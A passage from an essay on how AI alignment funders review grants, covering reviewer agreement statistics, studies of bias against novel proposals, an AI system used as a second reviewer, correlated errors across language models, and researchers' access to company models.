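Rubrics can also make errors more correlated. If a funder gives 20 points out of 100 for being useful within five years, every reviewer has to apply the same forecast, even those who disagree with it. Their scores may then agree more closely without being more accurate. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund defended having no universal criteria on related grounds, saying that the fund deliberately employed people with different principles. But publishing the 20-point rule lets outsiders challenge an assumption that reviewers might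 otherwise never write down.

A funder could ask reviewers to score a proposal's quality once and its relevance at least twice: once for a future in which deep learning soon produces powerful AI, and once for a future in which it doesn't. Each reviewer would also estimate how likely each future is. The funder could then see whether reviewers disagree about the proposal or about when powerful AI will arrive. If Open Philanthropy had kept such scores for MIRI, it could have updated those estimates as deep learning advanced, without asking anyone to reread the proofs.

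## Measuring how far reviewers agree

When several people independently score the same proposals, a funder can estimate how far they agree. The usual measure is the *intraclass correlation*, the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals rather than from reviewers or chance. It is 1 if reviewers always give a proposal the same score, and about 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance.

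### A worked example

Suppose three reviewers score four proposals from 1 (poor) to 7 (excellent):

| Proposal | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

If there were money for two grants, each reviewer would choose a different pair (A and B, A and C, or B and C), even though the averages look like a clear ranking.

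The intraclass correlation calculation starts with how much reviewers disagree about each proposal. The squared distances between the scores and their proposal's average add up to 20, and dividing by 8 gives a variance of 2.5. The divisor is 8 because each of the four proposals contributes two, since only two of its three scores can vary independently once the average is known. The four averages have a variance of 1.67, but disagreement alone would give averages of three scores a variance of 2.5/3 = 0.83, even if the proposals were equally good. That leaves 0.83 for real differences between proposals, so the intraclass correlation is 0.83 / (0.83 + 2.5) = 0.25.

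Averaging several reviewers' scores gives a more reliable result than using one. If r is the intraclass correlation for a single reviewer, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k independent reviewers:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

For the table, this is 0.75/1.5 = 0.5. *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) gives a realistic value of r = 0.26, based on 23,414 ratings of 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund. With that value, two independent reviewers reach a reliability of 0.52/1.26 = 0.41, and three reach 0.51. Nine reviewers are needed to pass 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability.

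The formula can't be applied directly to the two people who normally approve a grant at Coefficient Giving, because they don't score proposals independently.

### Four Norwegian funders

In September 2026, Hesselberg and colleagues published an analysis of 134,991 reviews from the Research Council of Norway, the Norwegian Cancer Society and two foundations, Dam and Kavli. Between 2013 and 2024, the reviewers had scored 28,573 applications on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers set out their hypotheses and methods in advance. They excluded incomplete records and applications with fewer than two comparable reviews, which left 89,284 reviews.

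The intraclass correlation for a single reviewer ranged from 0.18 at Dam to 0.29 at the Cancer Society. The funders used an average of 3.5 to 4.7 reviews per application, which raised the reliability of the average score to between 0.50 and 0.65. They would have needed roughly 8 to 14 independent reviewers to reach 0.75. These results are typical. Hesselberg and colleagues cite values from 0.17 to 0.37 for single reviewers at the US National Science Foundation.

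They also measured how far each score was from the average for its application, and estimated where the variation in those gaps came from:

| Source | Share of variation in disagreement |
|---|---|
| Application | 24.1% |
| Funder | 17.0% |
| Reviewer | 3.1% |
| Funding programme | 0.5% |
| Everything else (residual) | 55.2% |

These are shares of the variation in *disagreement*, not in scores, so the 24.1% isn't another intraclass correlation. It means some applications divided reviewers more than others. The funder share comes almost entirely from Kavli, which had only 12 reviewers. Without Kavli, it falls to 0.5%.

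The reviewer share of 3.1% means that few reviewers were consistently further from their colleagues than others were. Correcting every reviewer's severity would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. Reviewers could still have lasting tastes. If they all had strong but different preferences, they would all be about equally far from the average, and the reviewer share would still be close to zero. Hesselberg and colleagues explain that a clash between a particular reviewer and a particular application shows up in the application share or the residual, so the residual may contain a good deal of pattern error mixed with chance.

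Chance is probably a large part of why reviewers disagree with each other, because they don't always agree with themselves. In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, Schmaling and Gallo (2024) asked 83 experienced reviewers to score the same proposal summaries twice, two weeks apart. The average intraclass correlation between a reviewer's two sets of scores was 0.52 for a summary with no weaknesses and 0.31 to 0.47 for summaries with weaknesses.

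Subject experts disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers in the Norwegian data, perhaps because they noticed more to disagree about. In-depth reviews reduced disagreement by about 6%. Giving reviewers feedback on their scoring may not help much either. In *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 42 Dam reviewers to receive either detailed reports on their own scoring or general information about the last round. The detailed reports did not bring scores closer together.

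### The trouble with testing only good proposals

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. Their paper, *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, found no agreement about which applications were better. The outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers gave very different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

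All 25 applications had won funding, either at the first attempt or after revision. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, showed that the intraclass correlation falls when proposals are all similarly good, even if reviewers are no more erratic than usual. This is because the correlation compares differences between proposals with disagreement about each one. In a sample of 2,076 NIH applications of every quality, they estimated the correlation at 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for three. When they kept only about the best two-thirds of these applications, the estimate fell to zero.

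Dam shows the same effect. Its reviewers' scores were the closest together of the four Norwegian funders, at an average of 0.54 points from the mean, but it had the lowest intraclass correlation because its applications didn't differ much in score.

The experiment is therefore better evidence about the last stage of grant review, when a funder has removed the weak applications and has to choose among the rest. It is poor evidence that the whole process is a lottery. In a two-phase competition described in *Ranking versus rating in peer review of research grant applications*, the reliability of reviewers' ratings fell from 0.54 for all applicants to 0.25 for roughly the third who reached the second phase. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* cites a reanalysis of NIH grants in which scores predicted later results for the top 2% but hardly at all for the rest of the top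 20%, where the NIH usually has to set its funding cutoff.

In the first round of the Alignment Project, reviewers could probably agree about many of the applications that the UK AI Security Institute cut before the shortlist. A different panel would have been more likely to choose differently among the 101 that remained.

### If reviewers rarely agree, why worry about correlated judgment?

Low agreement among reviewers doesn't show that a portfolio is safe from repeated mistakes, because the intraclass correlation measures only how far different people agree on the same proposal. The risk to a portfolio, as with the ten theory proposals earlier, comes from one person's pattern error affecting many different proposals.

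Suppose that A and B in the invented table are experiments on current models, and C and D are theory. The three reviewers score the experiments 2 points higher on average, while Reviewer 1 scores them 3.5 points higher. Four proposals are far too few to show a real preference, but if the same gap appeared over forty, a fund run by Reviewer 1 would support much less theory than one run by either colleague. The three reviewers would still have an intraclass correlation of only 0.25.

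Who decides matters more when reviewers disagree. If all qualified reviewers gave similar scores, a funder could leave every decision to one of them and lose very little. When they differ as much as they do in these studies, relying on one person replaces a range of opinions with a single one.

Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, saw something similar in reviewers' writing. They had 412 scientists each review three of 48 NIH proposals. Reviewers of the same proposal used different kinds of words, but each reviewer's choice of words was similar across proposals. The study used a crude test that only counted words, and reviewers can have consistent writing habits without being biased in their judgment.

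A funder can look for pattern error without knowing which proposals are good. It needs several reviewers to score the same proposals independently, and enough proposals of each kind to compare each reviewer's preferences with the group's. This comparison can't reveal a preference that all the reviewers share.

The Spearman-Brown formula also does not distinguish shared insight from shared bias. It has the same denominator as the earlier formula for the effective number, but correlation there meant shared error, and here it counts as shared insight. Suppose an intraclass correlation of 0.26 consists of 0.16 from the proposals' true value and 0.10 from a bias that all the reviewers share. The average score from nine reviewers would still have a reliability of 0.76, so another nine with the same bias would give similar averages. But true value would account for only 0.16 / (0.26 + 0.74/9), or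 47%, of the variation in those averages. Adding more such reviewers could not raise that share above 62%.

Reviewers can agree because they all use the same shortcut. Forscher and colleagues found that three reviewers' ratings had a reliability of about 0.2 for a proposal's overall impact but about 0.3 for the quality of the investigator. They suggest that reviewers may be counting past grants and publications, which is easy to do consistently but is not necessarily a good guide to the project. Alignment reviewers might similarly rely on whether an applicant has worked at a well-known organisation.

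Discussion can also increase agreement within a panel without increasing agreement between panels. In *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) had four panels assess overlapping sets of applications drawn from a pool of 25. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement within panels rose from 0.09 before discussion to 0.67 in the final scores, but agreement between panels fell from 0.23 to −0.05. Only about a dozen applications reached discussion in more than one panel, so the fall is less certain than the rise.

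After discussion, reviewers on the same panel agreed more with each other, but the panels diverged from one another. A large medical funder runs many panels, so their errors partly cancel out. This happens much less in a field where one or two panels make most of the decisions.

### Proposals that divide reviewers

Funders could look for disagreement among reviewers if it were a sign of a risky but brilliant idea. The researchers in Carson's experiment seemed to reason this way when they favoured projects that reviewers disagreed about.

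Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018), in *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, examined 227 biomedical projects funded through the American Institute of Biological Sciences. Projects with better average scores received more citations, and those with the very best scores would be expected to receive about twice the norm for their field. Projects that had divided reviewers were cited neither more nor less than others. Their citation counts were also no more variable, whereas those of long shots would be expected to vary more.

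But the study could not include applications that one reviewer loved and the others disliked, because their average scores would have been too low to win funding. Most of the disagreement in the sample came from one reviewer giving a poor score to an application the others liked. The result is a reason not to fund a project merely because it divided reviewers, but it provides little evidence about whether a lone enthusiast could spot good projects among the rejected applications.

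### An AI system as a second reviewer

In 2026 the sole manager of the Corrigibility Research Fund used Anthropic's Claude to check decisions in the fund's first grant round. (Corrigibility is, roughly, an AI's disposition to accept and support human correction.) The manager first sorted the applications into "very promising", "promising" and "not promising", then had Claude assess 93 of them independently using a draft of the manager's written method.

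They disagreed about whether an application was promising at all in about 21% of cases. The published percentages are rounded, but they imply roughly these numbers, counting "very promising" as promising:

| | Claude: promising | Claude: not promising |
|---|---|---|
| **Manager: promising** | 13 | 10 |
| **Manager: not promising** | 9 | 61 |

The two reviewers agreed on 74 of the 93 applications, or 80%. Each rejected about three-quarters of the applications, and two people rejecting at random at those rates would agree 63% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (0.796 − 0.633) / (1 − 0.633) = 0.44. Kappa falls to about 0.3 if "promising" and "very promising" count as different answers.

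Across the three labels, Claude matched the manager 73% of the time, while always answering "Not Promising" would have matched about 75% of the time. Claude did better on the simpler question of whether an application was promising, at 80%. Always answering "Not Promising" would produce a kappa of zero in either case and would never identify an application to fund.

A kappa of 0.44 looks high compared with the average of 0.17 that Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010) found for referees of journal articles in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*. But some of the agreement arose because Claude worked from the manager's written instructions, which referees don't normally do with one another, and could sometimes see the manager's email replies to applicants.

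Of the 19 or so disagreements, the manager came round to Claude's view in about 12, Claude changed its verdict in about four after the manager improved the instructions, and the manager overruled Claude in three. This suggests that a second reading caught things the manager had missed, or at least that it was persuasive. Nobody yet knows which of them was right about the projects.

Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a more elaborate system, which ranked proposals using over a thousand head-to-head comparisons. It took two days and cost about $200, compared with roughly $3,000 for the usual first-round review. On more than 200 past applications, it was as good as the human generalists at identifying the ones the organisation went on to fund. This tests whether AI can reproduce a funder's choices, so a system that copied all of the funder's biases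 would do very well. The organisation also noticed that using AI might affect some fields or methods more than others, and doesn't yet know whether that would be a bias or an improvement.

### A new common judge

An AI reviewer gives a fund with one manager a second opinion, but if many funders rely on the same AI reviewer, the field could lose several independent opinions. Five independent funders who each have a 30% chance of overlooking a good but unusual proposal will all miss it about once in 400 times. If they all let the same model screen proposals first, and it is no better than they are, they will all miss it 30% of the time.

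Using different models would help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong.

More recent results are similar. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Kohli found that nine AI judges were equivalent to about two independent ones, and that more sophisticated ways of combining their votes closed at most 11% of the gap between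 the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

These questions had agreed answers, but grant proposals don't. Models might agree less about proposals, where there is more room for opinion, or more, if they have all learned the same idea of what good research looks like. Agreement also depends on the instructions. Five funders who each wrote their own would probably get more varied verdicts from one model than five who shared a template. A cautious funder could have AI look for reasons to reconsider rejected applications, as the Corrigibility Research Fund partly did, and leave the rejections to people. If the models shared a blind spot, some applicants would then miss a second look, but the blind spot wouldn't cause every funder to reject the same applicant.

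### What carries over to alignment

Most of this evidence comes from medicine and academic science, and alignment funders don't appear to have published comparable figures. Scores from one or two reviewers probably have low reliability in alignment too, because researchers disagree about what would count as progress and have fewer past successes to compare a proposal with. But open calls in alignment attract many clearly weak applications, which makes it easier for reviewers to agree across the whole pool.

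The studies are less useful for judging investigations by program officers. Norwegian reviewers scored a written application, while a program officer may spend months talking to the applicant and other researchers. That could make the judgment more accurate, but could also give personal impressions more weight. To find out, a funder would have to let two officers investigate the same proposals separately, which would be expensive but feasible for a small sample.

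The biggest difference is in the number of reviewers. In the Norwegian data, the Research Council had 3,803 reviewers, who each contributed about 20 reviews, while Dam had 49, who each contributed about 160. One Dam reviewer's tastes therefore affected about eight times as many applications as one Research Council reviewer's. Alignment funders are much closer to Dam in number of reviewers, and at some of them three or four people assess everything. The same low intraclass correlation is mostly unfair to individual applicants at the Research Council, but at a small alignment fund it can change which agendas survive.

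## Testing whether reviewers penalise new and rival ideas

Comparing reviewers with one another can't reveal a bias they all share, such as a dislike of unusual theories. To detect it, researchers have to compare how reviewers treat different kinds of proposal, preferably after assigning the reviewers at random.

A proposal is *novel* if it combines ideas that nobody has combined before, *risky* if it may well fail, and a *rival* if its success would make the reviewer's own approach look worse. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) gives examples of different kinds of risk. Making insulin with recombinant DNA in the late 1970s carried little scientific risk, because the basic gene-splicing techniques existed, but it was hard to do and several teams were racing to finish first. Handwashing carried little technical risk, but it endangered Ignaz Semmelweis's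 career because it contradicted the medical opinion of his day. In alignment, a routine experiment designed to show that a popular monitoring method fails would be a rival to that method without being novel.

### Random assignment at a medical school

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known experiment. In it, 142 researchers at a US medical school each scored 15 short proposals on endocrine disease, randomly assigned from a set of 150. This produced 2,130 scores from 1 to 10. Reviewers worked alone and didn't know who had written the proposals.

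A librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical subject terms. The researchers measured how close a proposal was to a reviewer's own work by comparing its terms with those on the reviewer's publications. They measured novelty by the share of a proposal's term pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a large database of life science papers.

Reviewers closest to a proposal's subject scored it about a point lower than those furthest from it, which is the opposite of favouritism towards their own area. Reviewers were assigned at random, so closeness must have caused the difference.

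Reviewers also gave lower scores to the most novel fifth of proposals, by an amount that Boudreau and colleagues call comparable to the effect of closeness. Among less novel proposals, a little extra novelty raised the score.

A one-point penalty would greatly reduce a proposal's chance of winning. The competition gave cash prizes to the top 12 proposals, or 8%. If the proposals' average scores followed a bell curve with the spread seen in the experiment, proposals that lost one point each would win only about 1.5% of the time.

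The evidence on novelty is weaker than the evidence on closeness because researchers cannot randomly assign novelty to proposals. Boudreau and colleagues adjusted for the applicants' publications and the proposals' subject and length, but could do so for only 689 of the scores. They concede that very novel proposals may be worse on average.

### Better informed and more favourable

Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that NIH reviewers were both better informed about projects in their own area and biased in favour of them, which looks like the opposite result.

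Li's data covered almost 100,000 applications. She treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Well-cited applicants may also be better scientists, so she compared applicants cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members, who have more influence than temporary ones. To judge rejected applications, she looked for papers the applicants had published on the proposed work anyway.

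In a 2013 draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, Li estimated that each additional permanent member of a review committee who had cited an applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as improving the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation. But those reviewers were better at recognising the strongest applications. According to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), the average quality of funded projects would fall by around 3% if the NIH excluded closely linked reviewers.

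Several differences between the two studies could explain the contrast. The NIH reviewers knew who the applicants were and discussed them in committee. Li also measured a link to a person's work, which isn't quite the same as knowledge of a topic.

*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) examines 1,450 reviews of 725 biomedical applications. The reviewers knew the applicants' names but did not discuss the applications with each other. Those who rated themselves as more expert were still harsher, although seniority affected the pattern. Hidden names therefore probably do not fully explain the harshness that Boudreau and colleagues found. But about 90% of the reviewers placed themselves at or near the top of the expertise scale, so the study provides little evidence about real outsiders.

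Plausibly, reviewers are stricter when they know a topic and more generous when they know and value the applicant's work. Hu and Huang (2022), in *Connections and Scientific Grants*, similarly found that researchers with a connection to a panel member were more likely to win grants from China's national science foundation. Alignment grantmakers usually know who is applying and often know the applicant personally, so Li's setting is closer to theirs. Her result also suggests that a funder that excluded everyone close to a proposal to avoid bias would lose their knowledge too.

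### Low scores carry more weight

Reviewers may also become more cautious when they see what others think. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, tested this in two medical grant competitions with 369 reviewers and 97 proposals. After reviewers scored a proposal, the researchers showed most of them made-up scores attributed to other reviewers and let them change their own.

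Reviewers lowered their scores by an average of 0.73 points after seeing lower scores, and raised them by 0.46 after seeing higher ones, on scales that ran to 8 or 9. Those who saw lower scores also wrote more about the proposal's flaws. The researchers had invented the scores, so this extra criticism was not a response to anything another reviewer had noticed.

The gap may be smaller than those averages suggest, because reviewers who started with a very high score could only see lower ones, and those who started with a very low score could only see higher ones. When the researchers kept only the middle scores, for which reviewers could have seen either, the simplest comparison showed a fall of 0.63 and a rise of 0.56. The gap widened again, to 0.91 against 0.51, when they compared each reviewer's responses across several proposals. Scores consistently fell by more than they rose, but the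 size of the gap is uncertain.

An earlier version of the study, *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?*, reported that it made no measurable difference whether the other reviewers supposedly came from a similar or distant field, so reviewers did not seem to dismiss outsiders' opinions.

### What happens to novel and risky work later

If novel work were generally worse, reviewers would be right to mark it down. In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) looked at how novel work fares after publication, using 773,311 papers from 2001. They counted a paper as highly novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together and it was in the top 1% of its field for the number and difficulty of these combinations.

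After 14 years, highly novel papers had 40% higher odds of being among the 1% most cited in their field than comparable papers with no new combinations. This is a small absolute difference, roughly 14 papers per 1,000 instead of 10. Highly novel papers also had 17% higher odds of being among the least cited tenth.

Highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited in their first couple of years, and became more likely only in the fourth year. Their advantage came from citations in other fields, while in their own field they did no better than average work. For example, a 2004 paper described an automatic tissue slicer built into an electron microscope, which helped researchers map the wiring of brains. The paper did not reach the top 1% of biology papers by citations until 2012.

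A funder that judged novel projects after two or three years would often underrate them. But the study covered only published papers, so it can't show how the ideas that reviewers rejected would have done.

*The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) summarises earlier research as showing that grant selection has limited ability to recognise and support novel proposals, especially from less established scholars. Azoulay and Greenblatt report results that complicate this. They analysed 103,164 cycles of the NIH's main research grant between 1980 and 2015 to test whether scientists who took more risks were less likely to have their grants renewed.

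Azoulay and Greenblatt used four measures of risk: unusually good or bad results, papers that disrupted earlier work, a change from the scientist's previous topics, and a topic that few others in the field were studying. Depending on the measure, the renewal rate for the riskiest tenth of grants was between 4 and 11 percentage points lower than for the safest tenth, which made the riskier grants about 10% to 24% less likely to be renewed. In the latest version of their abstract, they add that the penalty was larger for new investigators.

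Novelty had the opposite effect. Grants for more novel research were more likely to be renewed, so this large study found no general penalty for novelty. That doesn't refute the experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, because all of these grants had already passed one round of review, and the novel ones may have been unusually strong. Reviewers deciding on renewals could also look at results, not just a proposal. New ideas may therefore need the most help before their first grant.

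The penalty for risk is also open to question. Azoulay and Greenblatt inferred risk from what the first grant produced, so a grant could count as risky because it went badly and then lose its renewal for the same reason. Their best reply is that patents cited work from riskier renewed grants more often than work from safer ones. This suggests the NIH set too high a bar for risky projects, if patents are a fair measure of value.

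### Four explanations and how to test them

Reviewers might penalise unusual work for several reasons, and each calls for a different response from the funder:

| Explanation | A test that would help to single it out |
|---|---|
| Reviewers dislike risk | Ask for the chance of success and the value of success separately, and see whether reviewers reject projects that their own estimates favour |
| Unfamiliar work is harder to evaluate | Teach some reviewers the unfamiliar method first, and see whether the penalty shrinks |
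| Weaknesses count for more than strengths | Point out a strength to some reviewers and an equally important weakness to others, and compare the changes in score |
| Reviewers are loyal to a school | Have reviewers from two schools score the same proposals from both |

A fifth possibility is that reviewers are not biased and the unusual proposals are worse. Only the later results of these proposals, including rejected ones that went ahead with other funding, could settle that.

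The evidence that reviewers personally dislike risk is mixed. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, in *Choose Your Moments*, found that the scientists who knew most about a proposal's subject were the most eager to fund projects that divided reviewers. This preference weakened when budgets were tight but didn't disappear. Caution can also come from the rules for combining scores. Barnett and colleagues point out that when a funder averages scores, one panel member's low score can block an application that everyone else likes. A funder could therefore end up with a more cautious portfolio than most of its reviewers would have chosen.

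Boudreau and colleagues prefer the second explanation. They argue that experts misunderstand new ideas because they interpret them through mental models built for old ones. They also found that reviewers close to a proposal's subject penalised novelty about as much as those further away. This fits their account if the idea was new to everyone, but it also means choosing reviewers from the right field may not solve the problem.

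They found little sign that reviewers acted out of self-interest. Reviewers protecting their own work should have been especially hard on highly novel proposals close to it, and these reviewers weren't. But subject terms are a poor way to identify rivals. A supporter and a critic of the leading theory of Alzheimer's disease would publish under many of the same terms, so the experiment would count them as close colleagues.

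The fourth test in the table would be easy to run in alignment. For example, interpretability researchers might give interpretability proposals an average of 6 out of 10 and theory proposals 4, while theorists give both kinds 5. The interpretability researchers would then favour interpretability over theory by 2 points more than the theorists did. One group scoring more harshly overall couldn't explain that gap. Differences in proposal quality couldn't either, because both groups would have read the same proposals.

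The gap still wouldn't show which group was right. The interpretability researchers might be biased, or they might understand the promise of the work better, as Li's reviewers partly did. To find out, a funder would have to compare how well each group's scores predicted the results.

### After a leading scientist dies

A field can discourage new ideas without any reviewer rejecting them. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied subfields in which one of 452 eminent life scientists had died while still active, and compared these subfields with similar ones whose leading scientist was still alive.

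After a star scientist died early, the star's collaborators published much less in the subfield, while scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8% more. These newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. The timing of an early death is close to random, so it is hard to argue that the subfield was about to change anyway.

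Few of the stars were editing journals or sitting on grant committees when they died, so direct blocking can't explain most of the effect. Outsiders seem to have stayed away by choice, perhaps because they expected a hostile reception or thought the star had already covered the subject. They were also slower to enter subfields where the star's collaborators controlled funding or journals, or where the researchers were closely connected.

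A funder that checked only its own decisions would miss this effect, because scientists who stay away don't apply. The result doesn't show that leading scientists harm their fields overall. They may have built the subfields that newcomers later found worth entering, and the study can't show what would have happened without them.

### The malaria chief's complaint

In February 2008 *The New York Times* reported on a memorandum by Arata Kochi, who ran the malaria programme at the World Health Organization (WHO). Kochi wrote that the Gates Foundation's money was crucial but could have serious unintended consequences. He said that many leading malaria scientists now belonged to a "cartel" in which each person's funding was tied to that of the others. Because they all had an interest in protecting one another's work, he argued, independent reviewers for proposals were becoming hard to find.

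Tadataka Yamada, who led the foundation's global health programme, disagreed. He said that the foundation did not hold scientists captive and that it encouraged a lot of outside review.

Part of the dispute was over whether WHO should recommend giving infants preventive doses of a malaria drug at their routine vaccinations. Researchers funded by the foundation wanted it to, but Kochi thought the evidence was becoming less convincing and complained of aggressive pressure to approve the treatment.

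Later evidence mostly favoured the treatment. The foundation asked the US Institute of Medicine for an assessment, and in 2008 the institute's committee judged that the treatment deserved further investment. In a combined analysis of six trials, published in 2009, it reduced malaria in infants by about 30%. WHO recommended it in 2010 for areas where malaria was common and the drug still worked, but very few countries adopted it.

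Kochi's complaint about the reviewers could have been right even if he was wrong about the drug. The foundation had funded the consortium behind the combined analysis and commissioned the outside committee, so even the evidence that vindicated its scientists depended partly on its money. The most direct test of his complaint would be a count of the qualified reviewers who had no such ties, but nobody has published one. Kochi, too, had an interest in the outcome, because he was defending WHO's authority to set policy.

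Alignment has a similar problem on a smaller scale. When one funder supports most of the people who understand a subject, a second funder that wants an outside opinion may have to ask the first funder's grantees.

### One hypothesis in Alzheimer's research

According to the amyloid hypothesis, a build-up of the protein fragment amyloid-beta in the brain sets off Alzheimer's disease. In 2019 Sharon Begley of the health news site STAT reported on interviews with more than two dozen scientists who had worked on other explanations. They said that believers in amyloid had for decades influenced which grants won funding, which papers the best journals published and who got academic posts. Some blamed this for the lack of effective treatments.

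Defenders of the hypothesis replied that it had attracted money because the evidence was good. Rare mutations that increase amyloid-beta production cause Alzheimer's early in life, and another mutation that reduces it appears to protect against the disease. Other Alzheimer's research also received money. *Science* reported in 2022 that projects mentioning amyloid received about half of the NIH's Alzheimer's funding that year, and some of those projects were probably testing other ideas as well.

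The hypothesis has since had its first clear successes in patients. In a trial of 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's, published in 2023, the antibody lecanemab removed amyloid and slowed decline by 27% over 18 months, a difference of 0.45 points on an 18-point scale. Some patients had swelling or bleeding in the brain. US regulators gave the drug full approval in July 2023 and approved a similar one a year later.

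These results make it much harder to call the hypothesis a dead end, but they don't settle the complaint about grants. Reviewers can be right that an idea has merit and still give it too large a share of the money. A modest benefit after decades of research could mean that amyloid was a good bet on a very hard disease, or that the field would have done better with more variety. Neither the critics nor amyloid's supporters can show what the rejected projects would have achieved.

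Begley's interviews were also mainly with people who felt shut out. Some will have been rejected because their proposals were weak. A fair test would compare the amyloid and non-amyloid applications that reviewers turned down, preferably with the scores and the reviewers' research interests.

### What alignment funders could test

Alignment funders often say they want unusual projects with a small chance of a large benefit. These statements are weak evidence of what they will fund, because almost everyone in science agrees with them. In a survey cited by Barnett and colleagues, 90% of Australian researchers thought their country's main health funder should support risky research. Funders' actions are better evidence. Open Philanthropy gave money to MIRI partly because MIRI's work was so different, but the funder's 2025 call set a high bar for entirely new approaches to superintelligence.

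The biomedical studies make it plausible that alignment reviewers penalise very novel first proposals. The size of the penalty could be quite different in alignment, because program officers investigate proposals at greater length and often know the people involved. The size would also depend on how easily one sceptic can stop a grant, which differs between Coefficient Giving and Lightcone Commons.

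Funders already hold some of the data that would show whether they act on what they say. The most useful records would be:

- every application, including the rejected ones, with a label for its novelty and its agenda from someone who doesn't know the decision
- each reviewer's score before any discussion, along with the agenda that the reviewer works on
- the reviewer's estimates of how likely the project was to succeed and how much it would matter
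- what happened to the project, whether or not the funder paid for it.

Even the NIH can't offer all of this, because it destroys individual reviewers' scores to protect confidentiality. An alignment fund could keep them and publish only the totals.

Small funders would struggle to detect a penalty alone. If a funder approved 20% of conventional proposals and 10% of equally good novel ones, it would need about 200 proposals of each kind to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications in its first round, so it might have enough. Smaller funders could combine their records if they labelled proposals the same way.

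A simpler check uses only the funded projects. If a funder says it has made 50 grants with about a 10% chance of a major success each, around 45 should fall short. If nearly all of them deliver modest, predictable results and none is a major success, the funder is probably choosing safer work than it claims. Its staff would have to define a major success in writing before making the grants, because afterwards they could easily find five projects to label as major successes.

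Waiting for results is harder in alignment than in biology. The highly novel papers from 2001 didn't overtake ordinary ones until their fourth year, and a funder that expects transformative AI within three years would have to judge similarly novel alignment work sooner than that.

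## Checking who controls access to models and computing power

The researcher who wants to detect deception with probes can use a grant to buy as many answers from Claude, Anthropic's model, as the budget allows. But probes use the numbers inside a model, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't sell outsiders access to those numbers for their best models. The researcher has to persuade a company to cooperate or study a different model.

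When a project needs access to a company's model, the company can block it regardless of how many funders support it. If the company refuses 30% of good projects, a good project has at most a 70% chance of going ahead. If any of three companies' models would do, and each company independently refused 30% of good projects, that limit would rise to about 97%. If they all refused for the same reason, such as security, it would stay close to 70%.

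### Five levels of access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that auditors who can only send prompts and read answers will miss problems they could find with a model's internals and documentation. Alignment researchers have similar needs, which differ by agenda:

| Level | What it allows | Research that needs it | Usual route for outsiders |
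|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Sending prompts and reading answers | Tests of behaviour, jailbreaks, monitors that read a model's output | Pay the normal price |
| Fine-tuning | Training a copy further on chosen data | Teaching a model to misbehave on purpose, new alignment training | Open-weight models and a few company services |
| Internals | Reading and changing the model's weights and activity | Interpretability, including probes | Open-weight models |
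| Training record | Seeing the data and saved versions from during training | Theories of why training produces the behaviour it does | A few fully open models |
| Unreleased models | Testing a model before release or without its safeguards | Checking whether methods work on the strongest systems | An invitation from the company |

An *open-weight* model is one whose trained numbers anyone can download. These levels of access don't have a simple order from lowest to highest. A tester who can only chat with an unreleased model knows less about its internals than a student knows about those of an open-weight model they have downloaded.

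Some agendas need almost no access to models or computing power. A mathematician studying idealised agents can work without a model, and a team developing formal verification can practise on ordinary software, though proving something about a company's real systems would require that company's code. If every company ended outside access, these agendas and most work on open-weight models would continue, but outside tests of unreleased models would stop. A funder can check this risk to its grants by asking each applicant what level of access the project needs, whether anyone has agreed to provide it, and what the applicant would do if the provider withdrew it.

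### Credits worth $1,000

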